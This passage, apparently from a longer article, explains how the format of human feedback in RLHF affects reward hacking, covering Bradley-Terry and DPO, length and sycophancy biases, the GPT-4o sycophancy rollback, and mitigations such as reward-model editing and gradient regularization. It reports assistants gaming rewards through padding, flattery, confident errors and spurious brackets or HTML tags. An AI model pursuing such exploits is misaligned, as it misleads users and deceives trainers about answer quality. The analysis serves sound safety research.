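# How the format of human feedback affects reward hacking in preference-trained assistants

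## How human judgements train an assistant, and how training can exploit them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI assistant on people's judgements of its answers. Usually, people compare samples of the assistant's writing, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training moves the assistant towards answers that the second model scores highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised the method in 2017. By 2023 developers had used it on GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the method's weaknesses.

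Besides comparing answers, an annotator (the person who judges them) can mark the sentences that are wrong, rewrite the faulty parts, or explain the problem in words. These *feedback formats* convey different amounts of what the annotator thought. The difference matters because an assistant can learn to score well without giving better answers, a failure that researchers call *reward hacking*. Following a single judgement through training helps show how a format could make reward hacking easier or harder.

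### From a preference to a reward

An assistant starts as a language model that has learned to predict text from the internet. Developers then usually train it on example answers that people have written. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), explains that this method is limited because good examples are expensive and qualities such as tone or safety rarely have one correct answer to imitate. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. So the developers sample two responses to the same prompt and ask an annotator to choose the better one, which produces a *preference pair*.

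Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to various models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The second answer was preferred. It named the more recent president, but it was also longer, used full sentences and included a caveat, and the data does not record which of these differences led to the preference.

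Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that the chosen response is only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong. Some annotation interfaces let raters record how strongly they prefer a response. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale but reduced the ratings to a win or loss before training.

Training needs a number, and the usual bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the gap between their rewards:

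$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each wins half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

A *reward model* is a network that estimates $r$. Developers typically take a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single score. They then adjust the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, this means minimising

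$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing in this formula, so preference pairs carry information only about differences in reward. Fitting the reward is in effect a logistic regression on the features by which the two responses differ. Liu and colleagues show this for the simple case in which the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the weights are estimated from the winner's features minus the loser's. Any feature that winners tend to have and losers tend to lack can therefore gain weight, whether or not any annotator cared about it. The data also don't fully determine the reward outside the range they cover, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. It gives the example of a dataset in which every rejected response is obviously bad, which may be enough to learn coarse preferences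 about format but not subtle truthfulness.

### From a reward to a changed assistant

The next step changes the assistant itself. Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, written $\pi$, because training treats it as something that chooses responses. Reinforcement learning has the policy produce responses, scores them with the reward model, and makes the high scorers more probable. Left alone, this process tends to wander into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage:

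$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

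where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the ideal policy takes the old probabilities and multiplies each by an exponential of the reward. Small advantages grow quickly under this rule. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, part of a 2026 course on RLHF, gives 0.05 as the value of $\beta$ in one public training codebase. At that setting a response that scores a mere 0.1 above another becomes about seven times likelier relative to it than it was before. If the 0.1 came from a compliment in the first line, compliments multiply.

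The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on, but it does not depend on whether the reward is deserved. It is also less common than it was. Lambert reports that several 2026 recipes for training agents, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, drop it. This is partly because such training often bases its reward on an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, and Lambert considers these rewards much harder to over-optimise than a learned reward model.

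Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, which they set out in *Direct Preference Optimization* and which goes by the initials DPO, runs the exact solution backwards. If the best policy follows from the reward, then the reward follows from the best policy: it equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards, so the extra term cancels, and the policy can learn from the pairs directly by minimising

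$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The change is larger when the policy currently ranks the two in the wrong order. DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning and takes less compute, and in the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or beat reinforcement learning on response quality. Those results don't show that DPO is less prone to reward hacking. It has no separate reward model to exploit, but the policy learns from the same pairs under the same Bradley-Terry assumption. The probability of a response is also a product over all its tokens (the words and word fragments from which a model builds text), and standard DPO weights every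 token equally, so it reinforces a compliment in the preferred response as strongly as the fact that made the response preferred.

### What reward hacking is and where it comes from

Reward hacking means gaining a higher training score without the improvement that the score was meant to measure. A specific way to do this, such as padding an answer or flattering the user, is an *exploit*. Some authors define reward hacking more narrowly. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for optimisation that raises the training score while making the response worse by the standard the score was meant to measure. They treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The broader definition also includes a padded answer that scores higher but is no better than the short one.

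An over-optimised policy gets better at earning reward, even on new prompts, but the reward no longer reflects what it was meant to measure. This differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from the same course, describes the standard demonstration, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in 2023. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimised policies against the small models. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores for the same policies rose, peaked and then fell. Among the small models, bigger ones delayed the fall and made it more gradual.

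Where does the score come apart from its purpose? Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) supply a useful notation in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguish three rewards that a response might receive:

- $R^{*}$, the ideal reward: what developers actually want, such as whether the answer is correct. Establishing it typically takes experts with no time limit, so it is too expensive to use at scale.
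- $R^{\text{human}}$, the human reward: the verdict of an ordinary annotator, usually in a hurry.
- $R^{\text{train}}$, the training reward: the automatic score that the policy is optimised for, usually from a reward model that imitates $R^{\text{human}}$.

Reward hacking can arise between any two neighbours in this chain. If $R^{\text{train}}$ is high and $R^{\text{human}}$ is low, the reward model does not match what annotators want. It rewards some feature that correlated with their choices, which *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes as the typical cause of hacking in language models. Crude cases are easy to recognise, such as the policies Lambert mentions that repeat rare tokens because of some accident in the reward model's training. The experiment by Gao and colleagues also concerns this gap between the reward model and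 annotators. It used a large model in place of annotators and treated that model's judgements as correct by definition, so the result cannot show what happens when annotators are wrong.

If $R^{\text{human}}$ is high and $R^{*}$ is low, the annotators have misjudged what is true or good, and a reward model that fits their judgements perfectly would reproduce the mistake. In an example from Casper and colleagues, developers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object, using the judgements of people who watched flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move between the object and the viewer, which the annotators could not distinguish from grasping. In text, confidence and agreement can mislead annotators in a similar way. A labeller may reward a confident answer that is wrong, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Sharma and colleagues, cited in *Rater State Bias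 in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), analysed existing preference data and found that people tend to prefer responses that match the user's views.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a bias grows in training. They considered prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Under light optimisation, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) increases if the starting model's responses that agree with the belief have a higher average reward than those that correct it. The shift also scales with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the starting model's probability of agreeing, so it is largest when the model is undecided and small when it almost always corrects the user. In their simulations, which measured the change in behaviour directly, reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. On their analysis,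 optimisation amplifies a bias that the learned reward picked up from the annotators' choices.

An incident at OpenAI shows how hard this kind of hacking is for developers to detect. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o that would validate nearly anything a user told it, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert, who draws on the company's own account, a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had overpowered the other rewards. The update did well in offline tests, and users who tried it in trials preferred it. Some expert testers thought it felt off, but no test at the time measured sycophancy.

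The two kinds of failure need different remedies. More data from the same annotators, or a larger reward model, can bring $R^{\text{train}}$ closer to $R^{\text{human}}$, but neither brings $R^{\text{human}}$ closer to $R^{*}$. Showing annotators high-scoring responses will expose the first kind of failure, because they will reject those responses, but it won't expose the second, which consists of responses they approve. Wen and colleagues consider the second kind more harmful for this reason. In their experiment, people approved more of a model's answers after RLHF, although the answers were hardly more often correct. One exploit can involve both kinds of failure. Padding, for example, may raise the reward because the preferred responses in the data merely happened to be long, and also because, as Lambert notes, average users read a longer answer as more thorough and trustworthy.

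### What a preference is made of

The format of the feedback comes in at the start of the chain, where an annotator's opinion turns into data. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, gave the clearest account of what can go wrong there. They were training models that describe images, and they proposed corrections as an alternative to rankings, but their analysis applies to any pair of responses. They write the whole difference $Y$ between a preferred and a rejected response as a sum:

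$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is the behaviour that people want, such as accuracy. $Y_s$ covers *incidental differences*, which correlate with the preference in the data but don't cause it, such as a word that appears more often in winning answers. $Y_n$ is random variation in how the same thing is worded. In the South African example, naming the right president belongs to $Y_p$ and the exact phrasing to $Y_n$. The label doesn't show whether the extra length is $Y_s$ or part of what the person liked.

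Training should fit $Y_p$ alone, but a ranking reflects all of $Y$ without separating its parts. Random wording has no consistent direction, so it averages out with enough data, but incidental differences ($Y_s$) do not. If accurate answers in a dataset are nearly always longer, ten times as many pairs from the same source will leave accuracy and length just as correlated, and a policy that can produce long answers more easily than accurate ones will produce long answers. Yu and colleagues identify fitting to $Y_s$ as a route to reward hacking.

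With comparisons, the learning algorithm has to separate the three terms statistically, over many pairs. Other formats have the annotator do some of the separating, either by marking the part that mattered or by producing a pair in which little else differs. This difference is the main reason to expect the format to affect reward hacking, but the reason is theoretical, since nobody observes the three terms separately.

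The decomposition also leaves out anything that influences human judgement but should not. $Y_s$ is by definition unrelated to human judgement, and $Y_p$ is what is truly good, so flattery that an annotator enjoyed fits neither. The scheme describes how $R^{\text{train}}$ departs from $R^{\text{human}}$, but not how $R^{\text{human}}$ departs from $R^{*}$.

### One bad answer in four formats

Suppose that someone asks an assistant how to clean mould off bathroom grout with bleach, and gets this reply, which will be response A:

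> What a great question! It is lovely to see someone take such care of their home. Mix one part bleach with ten parts water, brush it into the grout, leave it for ten minutes and rinse. Use hot water, because heat makes bleach stronger.
>
> A clean bathroom is worth the effort for many reasons. It is a pleasant place to start the day, guests notice it, and a regular routine keeps the whole house feeling fresh.

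The reply opens with flattery. The sentence about hot water is false, because heat breaks bleach down and weakens it. The second paragraph is padding. The reply also fails to warn that mixing bleach with ammonia or an acid such as vinegar releases poisonous gas, which anyone using bleach needs to know. The example is invented, but its faults are typical. *HARVE* (2026) lists known hacks of reward models, several of them from legal questions. The list includes padding, reasoning that favours the outcome the user wants, confident errors and dropped caveats.

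A *whole-response comparison* requires a second reply. Suppose response B reads: "Mix one part bleach with ten parts cold water. Scrub it in with an old toothbrush, wait ten minutes and rinse well." An annotator who knows about bleach prefers B. The table shows what data each format produces if the annotator notices everything.

| Fault in response A | Comparison with B | Segment labels | Correction | Written critique |
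|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | "B is better" | Opening two sentences: flattery | Sentences deleted | "Drop the compliments." |
| False sentence | The same mark, "B is better" | Hot-water sentence: false | "Use cold water, because heat weakens bleach." | "Heat weakens bleach. It should say cold water." |
| Padding | The same mark, "B is better" | Second paragraph: irrelevant | Paragraph deleted | "The last paragraph adds nothing." |
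| Missing warning | Nothing, since B omits it too | Nothing, unless the scheme has a label for omissions | Warning added | "Must warn against mixing bleach with ammonia or vinegar." |

The comparison records only which response the annotator preferred overall. It doesn't show whether B won because of the cold water, because it is far shorter or because it mentions a toothbrush, and a reward model could put weight on any of these. The comparison also gives no information about the missing warning, because a fault that both responses share cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula. A different annotator might like the compliment, mistake A's length for thoroughness and choose A, and the false sentence would then enter the data as part of the preferred response.

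*Segment labels* mark parts of a response as good or bad and often give the type of fault. They have a finer *granularity* than comparisons, meaning that the unit being judged is smaller. Professional translators have long worked this way. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback on generated text, gives an example in which "worst", a mistranslation of the Portuguese for "best", is marked as a major accuracy error, and a wrong verb form beside it as a minor fluency error. Segment labels are poorly suited to omissions, because a label has to be attached to some text. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, describe a project that addressed this by labelling segments for relevance and factual accuracy and comparing whole responses for completeness.

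A *correction* is an edited version of the response that changes only what was wrong. It gives a new preference pair, with the edited text as the winner and the original as the loser. The instruction to mix, brush, leave and rinse is identical in both, which removes most of the random variation, including the difference over the toothbrush. The pair shows the edits but not the reasons for them. Because the annotator cut a paragraph, the two versions also differ in length, and a reward model could still learn that shorter is better. The edits also depend heavily on what annotators are told to correct. Yu and colleagues asked theirs to correct factual errors about an image. Under a rule like that, the compliments and the padding would stay in both versions and cancel out, as the missing warning does in the comparison.

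A *written critique* is the only one of the four that records why something is wrong, and it can cover what is missing as easily as what is present. But a person or model has to turn it into a score or a better answer before it can be used for training, and that step can introduce errors. Asking evaluators about fixed criteria ("Does the reply warn against mixing bleach with other cleaners?") limits what they can say but makes their answers easy to count.

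Richer feedback formats cost more. *Bridging the Gap* notes that simple formats are generally easier to collect and to use in training but contain less information. A developer may be able to buy several comparisons for the price of one careful correction, and together those comparisons might clarify what a single one leaves ambiguous.

The table also depends on the annotator noticing every error. Someone who believes that hot water makes bleach stronger will not label the sentence that says so, edit it, or write a criticism of it.

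## The case for comparing whole responses

Comparing whole responses is still the usual way to collect human feedback for training, although it looks like the weakest of the four formats in the grout example, where a single mark, "B is better", has to cover every fault. Developers have practical reasons for using it, and its defenders answer the charge that it invites reward hacking.

The most obvious reason to compare whole responses is cost. Lambert explains that preference data works best when the responses come from the model in training or a close relative, so developers have to collect more as the model changes. The Llama 2 team collected its data in 14 stages. A fairly small contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000 and runs for about six weeks, and developers expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. A format that takes annotators longer to learn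 slows every round. Comparisons take little teaching, and ordinary users can supply them when a chat application shows two answers and asks which is better. Developers can train on the results directly with the Bradley-Terry loss or DPO, without deciding beforehand how heavily to penalize a compliment relative to a false sentence.

Comparisons also cover qualities that belong to no single segment. An answer can consist of good sentences in a confusing order, or contradict in its last paragraph what it recommended in its first. Liu and colleagues, in their survey for statisticians, list politeness and creativity among the qualities that are hard to specify but easy to compare. Completeness is another such quality. If reply B to the grout question had warned against mixing bleach with ammonia, an annotator could have chosen it for that reason without needing a special label for omissions.

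On this view, a reward model that learns from such data to reward length has made a statistical mistake, which should be corrected with statistical methods. Developers can apply a better reward model or training algorithm to all the comparisons they already have, whereas a new feedback format means paying for new annotation.

### Rankings, grades, scores and thumbs

The simplest comparison asks a rater to choose between two responses. Ranking several at once yields more data per reading, since a ranking of four responses contains six pairs. But the order of two responses can depend on what else is in the set. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with two Llama 3 models as judges. Replacing the third response reversed the order of the first two in 7% to 17% of cases. In pairwise choices, the judges preferred A to B and B to C but did not prefer A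 to C in 8% to 11% of cases. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single number, so it cannot represent such preferences and treats them as noise.

Many interfaces also offer "slightly better" or a tie, which researchers call *ordinal feedback*. Developers often waste it. The Llama 3 annotators chose among four strengths of preference, and the developers merged the top two and discarded the rest, as Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, point out. They propose turning each label into a fraction $Z$, such as 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for a tie, and minimising

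$$-Z \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big) - (1-Z)\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)\big).$$

With $Z=1$ this is the ordinary loss, which always falls as the first response's lead in reward grows. With $Z=0.75$ the loss is lowest when that lead is about 1.1, which gives the first response a 75% chance of winning. A tie pulls the two rewards together. The method assumes that labels are right on average, so the researchers suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would agree.

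They tested the idea on labels simulated by a large reward model instead of labels from human annotators. On pairs from a different source than the training data, a small Llama reward model ranked 76.7% correctly after training on binary labels, 80.2% with three levels and 81.0% with five. On pairs from the same source, the formats differed by less than half a percentage point. These figures measure how well the reward model ranks responses. They did not train a policy to see whether it would hack the reward less.

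Real "slightly better" marks are also noisier than simulated ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants use what they remember about a user, people judged 75 pairs of responses twice. They preferred the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The researchers left the weaker preferences out of their tests. Fractional labels are a compromise that keeps these judgements but gives them less influence on the reward.

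An absolute score rates one response by itself, for example from 1 to 7, and a reward model can learn to predict the number directly. Unlike a choice between two responses, scores can show that both are bad. But people use scales differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) tested both formats with human experts judging aesthetics, a different task from judging an assistant's answers. The share of extreme scores ranged from 10% for one expert to 81% for another, and the experts agreed more closely when they compared items in pairs.

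The cheapest variant is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response, which users provide for free. Some algorithms can learn from these ratings without paired responses, but the ratings record what pleased the user at the time. OpenAI used them to train the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew.

### Do scores and choices agree?

Scoring responses and choosing between them often produce different preferences, so the decision between the two formats is not just a matter of convenience. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both scores and choices for the same responses, converted the scores into choices and counted the mismatches. The results differed in just under 60% of cases, both for people (500 comparisons) and for GPT-3.5 (42,000 comparisons).

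That figure overstates the conflict, because in three quarters of the human mismatches one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Where both produced a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 figure is cleaner because the same judge gave both kinds of feedback. Some of the human figure is ordinary disagreement between people, since the researchers collected the scores and choices independently, and people who compared the same pair matched the majority view only about 63% of the time. Most mismatches involved responses of similar quality.

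The format also affected which system looked best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from the same small assistant. When people compared the picks with a reference model's answers, the reward model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on choices and 5.0 for the one trained on scores. Although both evaluations measured answer quality, the reward model trained on the same format as the evaluation had the larger gain in each.

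Tripathi and colleagues found that surface features swayed AI judges much more when the judges chose between two responses than when they scored each one separately. The judges were four open Llama and Qwen models. The researchers had another model rewrite the response a judge had rejected, telling it to make the response more confident, wordier or more flattering but to keep the content the same. The judge then changed its preference in about 35% of cases when choosing between the two responses, and in about 9% when scoring them separately. Direct comparison seems to magnify any difference between responses. When both responses followed a set of formatting instructions equally well, separate scores tied in at least 85% of cases, while judges choosing between them declared a tie in at most 7%.

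But a score can be stable because it is insensitive. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-3.5 gave most responses a 5 or a 6, and a judge that uses so narrow a range will rarely change its verdict for any reason. In *Elo-Evolve* (2026), absolute scores had almost no correlation with expert judgements ($R^2 = 0.003$). Pairwise choices were far less noisy, but were still right only 55% of the time when the responses were one quality level apart. The scores in the experiment by Tripathi and colleagues were more informative, since they still identified the response that followed instructions when the worse one sounded confident. But that experiment tested model judges, and the result may not carry over to people.

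Developers can also collect both ratings and choices. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), from a team at NVIDIA, added human choices to a dataset that already had human ratings. The team used this matched data to make the first comparison of reward models trained on each kind of feedback, then combined the two. An assistant trained with the resulting reward model did well on Arena Hard, a benchmark that measures answer quality but not reward hacking.

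### How length gets into the reward

Suppose a reward model has learned this rule from comparisons:

$$r = 1.0 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.3 \times \text{length in hundreds of words}$$

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The 0.3 is the weight that best fits the annotators' choices, rather than a value a developer picked. The responses they preferred tended to be longer.

A wrong answer of 100 words scores 0.3. Fixing the error raises the score to 1.3, while leaving the error in and adding 400 words raises it to 1.5. Doing both would score higher still, but padding is easier. With a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.05$, the long wrong answer's lead of 0.2 multiplies its odds relative to the short correct answer by $e^{4}$, or about 55.

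An ordinary test of the reward model could miss this fault. Padding outweighs accuracy only when the wrong answer is at least 334 words longer. If no two responses in the test set differ by that much, the reward model ranks every correct answer above every wrong one and scores perfectly. The problem appears once training has produced answers longer than any in the test.

Early studies found this pattern in practice. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singhal and colleagues, and later Park and colleagues, documented rewards that rose with length and policies that became wordy, under both reinforcement learning and DPO. Not every dataset has this bias. Bansal and colleagues found no noticeable difference in length between preferred and rejected responses, although their responses were at most 128 tokens long, which left little room for padding.

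Reward models have since changed. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of one older and four recent models on school maths problems. Each model was given a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a correct answer stretched to about 480 words. The older model favoured the long correct answers but did no better than chance when the answers were of normal length. Several of the newer models instead sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and apparently overcorrected.

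Other surface features still affect scores. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure", and they picked the correct answer much less often when it alone sounded unsure. Their scores also varied with how closely a text resembled the style of particular language models. The correlation was weak on average, about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models. Lambert lists formatting habits among the known biases in preference data and considers them, like wordiness, easier to detect and correct than sycophancy.

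The bias toward agreeing with the user has proved more persistent. Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model got right, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, and the older model did worst. AI judges can introduce the same bias. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers had Gemma, an open model from Google, choose between responses using the principles that Anthropic publishes for its assistant Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

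### Removing a bias from the reward model

The reward model turns comparisons into scores, so a developer can try to correct problems there. Some methods change how the reward model learns. For example, information-bottleneck reward models are trained to discard details that don't help predict the preference. Fein and colleagues instead edit a finished reward model, using few examples and no retraining.

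Before a reward model gives a score, it represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, a vector $h$. The researchers collect these vectors for wordy and for concise versions of the same correct answers. Subtracting the average concise vector from the average wordy one, and scaling the result to length 1, gives a direction $p$ that stands for wordiness. They then remove that direction from every new response before the model scores it:

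$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

The term $p^{\top}h$ measures how far the response lies along the direction. In the example above, a perfect version of this edit would change the 0.3 to zero and leave the 1.0 unchanged.

The edit reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.611 to 0.067 in the older reward model. It also reduced the newer models' bias against long correct answers. Average accuracy on a general benchmark for reward models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. To test the edit when answers are selected for high reward, the researchers had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to maths problems. The share of correct picks rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. A similar edit for expressions of uncertainty reduced the penalty on cautious answers.

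The method failed on sycophancy because the researchers could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other harm. Users are often right, so the direction that represents agreement in these models also carries useful information. The researchers classed sensitivity to the style of particular models as similarly resistant to the method.

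Successfully correcting one exploit can lead to another. Lamparth and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the previous one, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a strong reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. Average response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence, its confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused none of these problems. One likely reason is that caveats add length, so the penalty discourages them, and reward models already give confident answers higher scores. Sycophancy and accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change significantly. Although the experiment used one small model and one crude penalty, it directly measured one exploit replacing another.

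Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published methods for removing such biases. None had enough reported evidence to show that it removed a bias without shifting it to another feature. They also proved that no test on a fixed set of responses can show this, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. This is because, as in the length example, training leads the policy to produce responses that the test set does not represent. They recommend optimising a policy against the corrected reward and measuring at least the length, confidence and sycophancy of its responses.

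### Gradient regularization

Another approach changes how the policy learns from the reward model without changing the reward model itself. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that many exploits are narrow peaks in the reward. For instance, an odd bracket may raise a score sharply without improving the answer.

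Their argument links the policy's parameters to the accuracy of the reward. During training, the gradient shows which way to change the parameters to raise the reward, and its size shows how steeply the reward rises. Penalising large gradients steers training towards broad, flat maxima, where a small change in the parameters hardly affects the reward. Under some assumptions, a policy at a flat maximum rarely produces two similar responses with very different rewards. The argument also assumes that true quality changes gradually, so if two nearly identical responses get very different rewards, at least one of those rewards must be wrong. A policy that rarely produces such pairs therefore stays where the reward model is more accurate.

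If $J(\phi)$ is the average reward of a policy with parameters $\phi$, training maximises

$$J(\phi) - \gamma \,\lVert \nabla J(\phi) \rVert^{2},$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Working out the penalty's effect exactly would be expensive, so the researchers estimate it. They compute the gradient $g$ of the loss $-J$, move the parameters a tiny distance $\varepsilon g$, and compute the gradient again to get $g'$. The difference shows how quickly the slope is changing, and the update uses both:

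$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\, g - \frac{\eta\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{g' - g}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. Both gradients use the same sampled responses, which keeps the extra computation low. In one setup the update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the responses took over seven seconds.

The theory assumes that responses vary continuously, which text does not, so the experiments matter more than the proof. In a summarisation task with a large reward model in place of annotators, the gradient, the sharpness of the maximum and the error of the trained reward model fell together. The researchers then compared their method with no penalty and with the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model, on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes:

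| Task and source of the reward | What the result measures | No penalty | Drift penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, reward model (3B) | Win rate, judged by GPT-4.1 Nano | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| School maths, automatic check (1.5B) | Correct answers | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| School maths, model as judge (0.5B) | Correct answers | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
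| School maths, model as judge (1.5B) | Correct answers | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The two rows with a model as judge are the clearest evidence about reward hacking, because the researchers could compare the judge's scores with the true answers. Without a penalty, the smaller policy learned to add extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, which raised the judge's scores while accuracy fell. The gradient grew as the hacking began. The larger policy's accuracy ended far below the 37.5% it had before training. The win rates in the first row measure general answer quality, and GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the final comparisons.

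Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method might favour a maximum that is flat but wrong. They did not see this happen, but the length example suggests where it could. Every extra 100 words adds 0.3 to the reward, so the reward climbs steadily and has no narrow peak to avoid. The experiments can't show whether gradient regularization helps with that kind of exploit, because the training data did not reflect any human annotator's taste for length or flattery.

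### When annotators preferred the exploit

Better training can therefore substantially reduce exploits that annotators would reject if they saw them. Gradient regularization is suited to accidental peaks in the reward, such as the brackets. Editing the reward model is suited to exploits of a simple feature that a developer can name, such as wordiness, provided someone checks what the policy does instead.

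When annotators liked the exploit, however, even a reward learned perfectly from unlimited comparisons keeps their bias, as Shapira and colleagues show for agreement with the user. A training method that keeps the policy where the reward model predicts human choices well therefore does not discourage flattery.

Developers can still overrule the annotators. The edit for length does this by removing the preference for wordy answers, whether it came from a coincidence in the data or from people who mistook length for thoroughness. *From Constitutions to Control* explicitly penalised sycophancy, and three models became less sensitive to users' stated opinions, even on types of text left out of training. But that method relied on knowing which bias to look for and on a reward model that scored sycophancy separately from other qualities, and a plain record of which response won provides neither.

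## The case for labelling segments by type of error

A comparison does not show where a response went wrong. When response A in the bleach example loses to response B, training penalizes its correct mixing instructions as well as its false sentence about hot water. Advocates of segment labels argue that marking where errors occur lets training reward and penalize the right words. They also argue that labelling each type of error separately prevents a strength, such as accuracy, from hiding a flaw, such as padding.

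*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) is the founding study. One of its experiments changes only where the reward is placed, and another also distinguishes types of error.

### Placing the reward

Ordinary RLHF assigns the whole reward at the last token of the response, so the training algorithm has to infer from many responses which earlier tokens contributed to it.

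Wu and colleagues tested an alternative on toxic language. They had GPT-2 continue prompts that tend to provoke offensive text and scored the results with Perspective, a classifier trained on millions of human annotations. One policy received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the finished text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity of the text before that sentence minus the toxicity of the text including it. These rewards add up to the same total as the single reward, apart from a constant, because the intermediate scores cancel. The two policies were therefore in effect trained toward the same goal, and differed only in when they received the reward.

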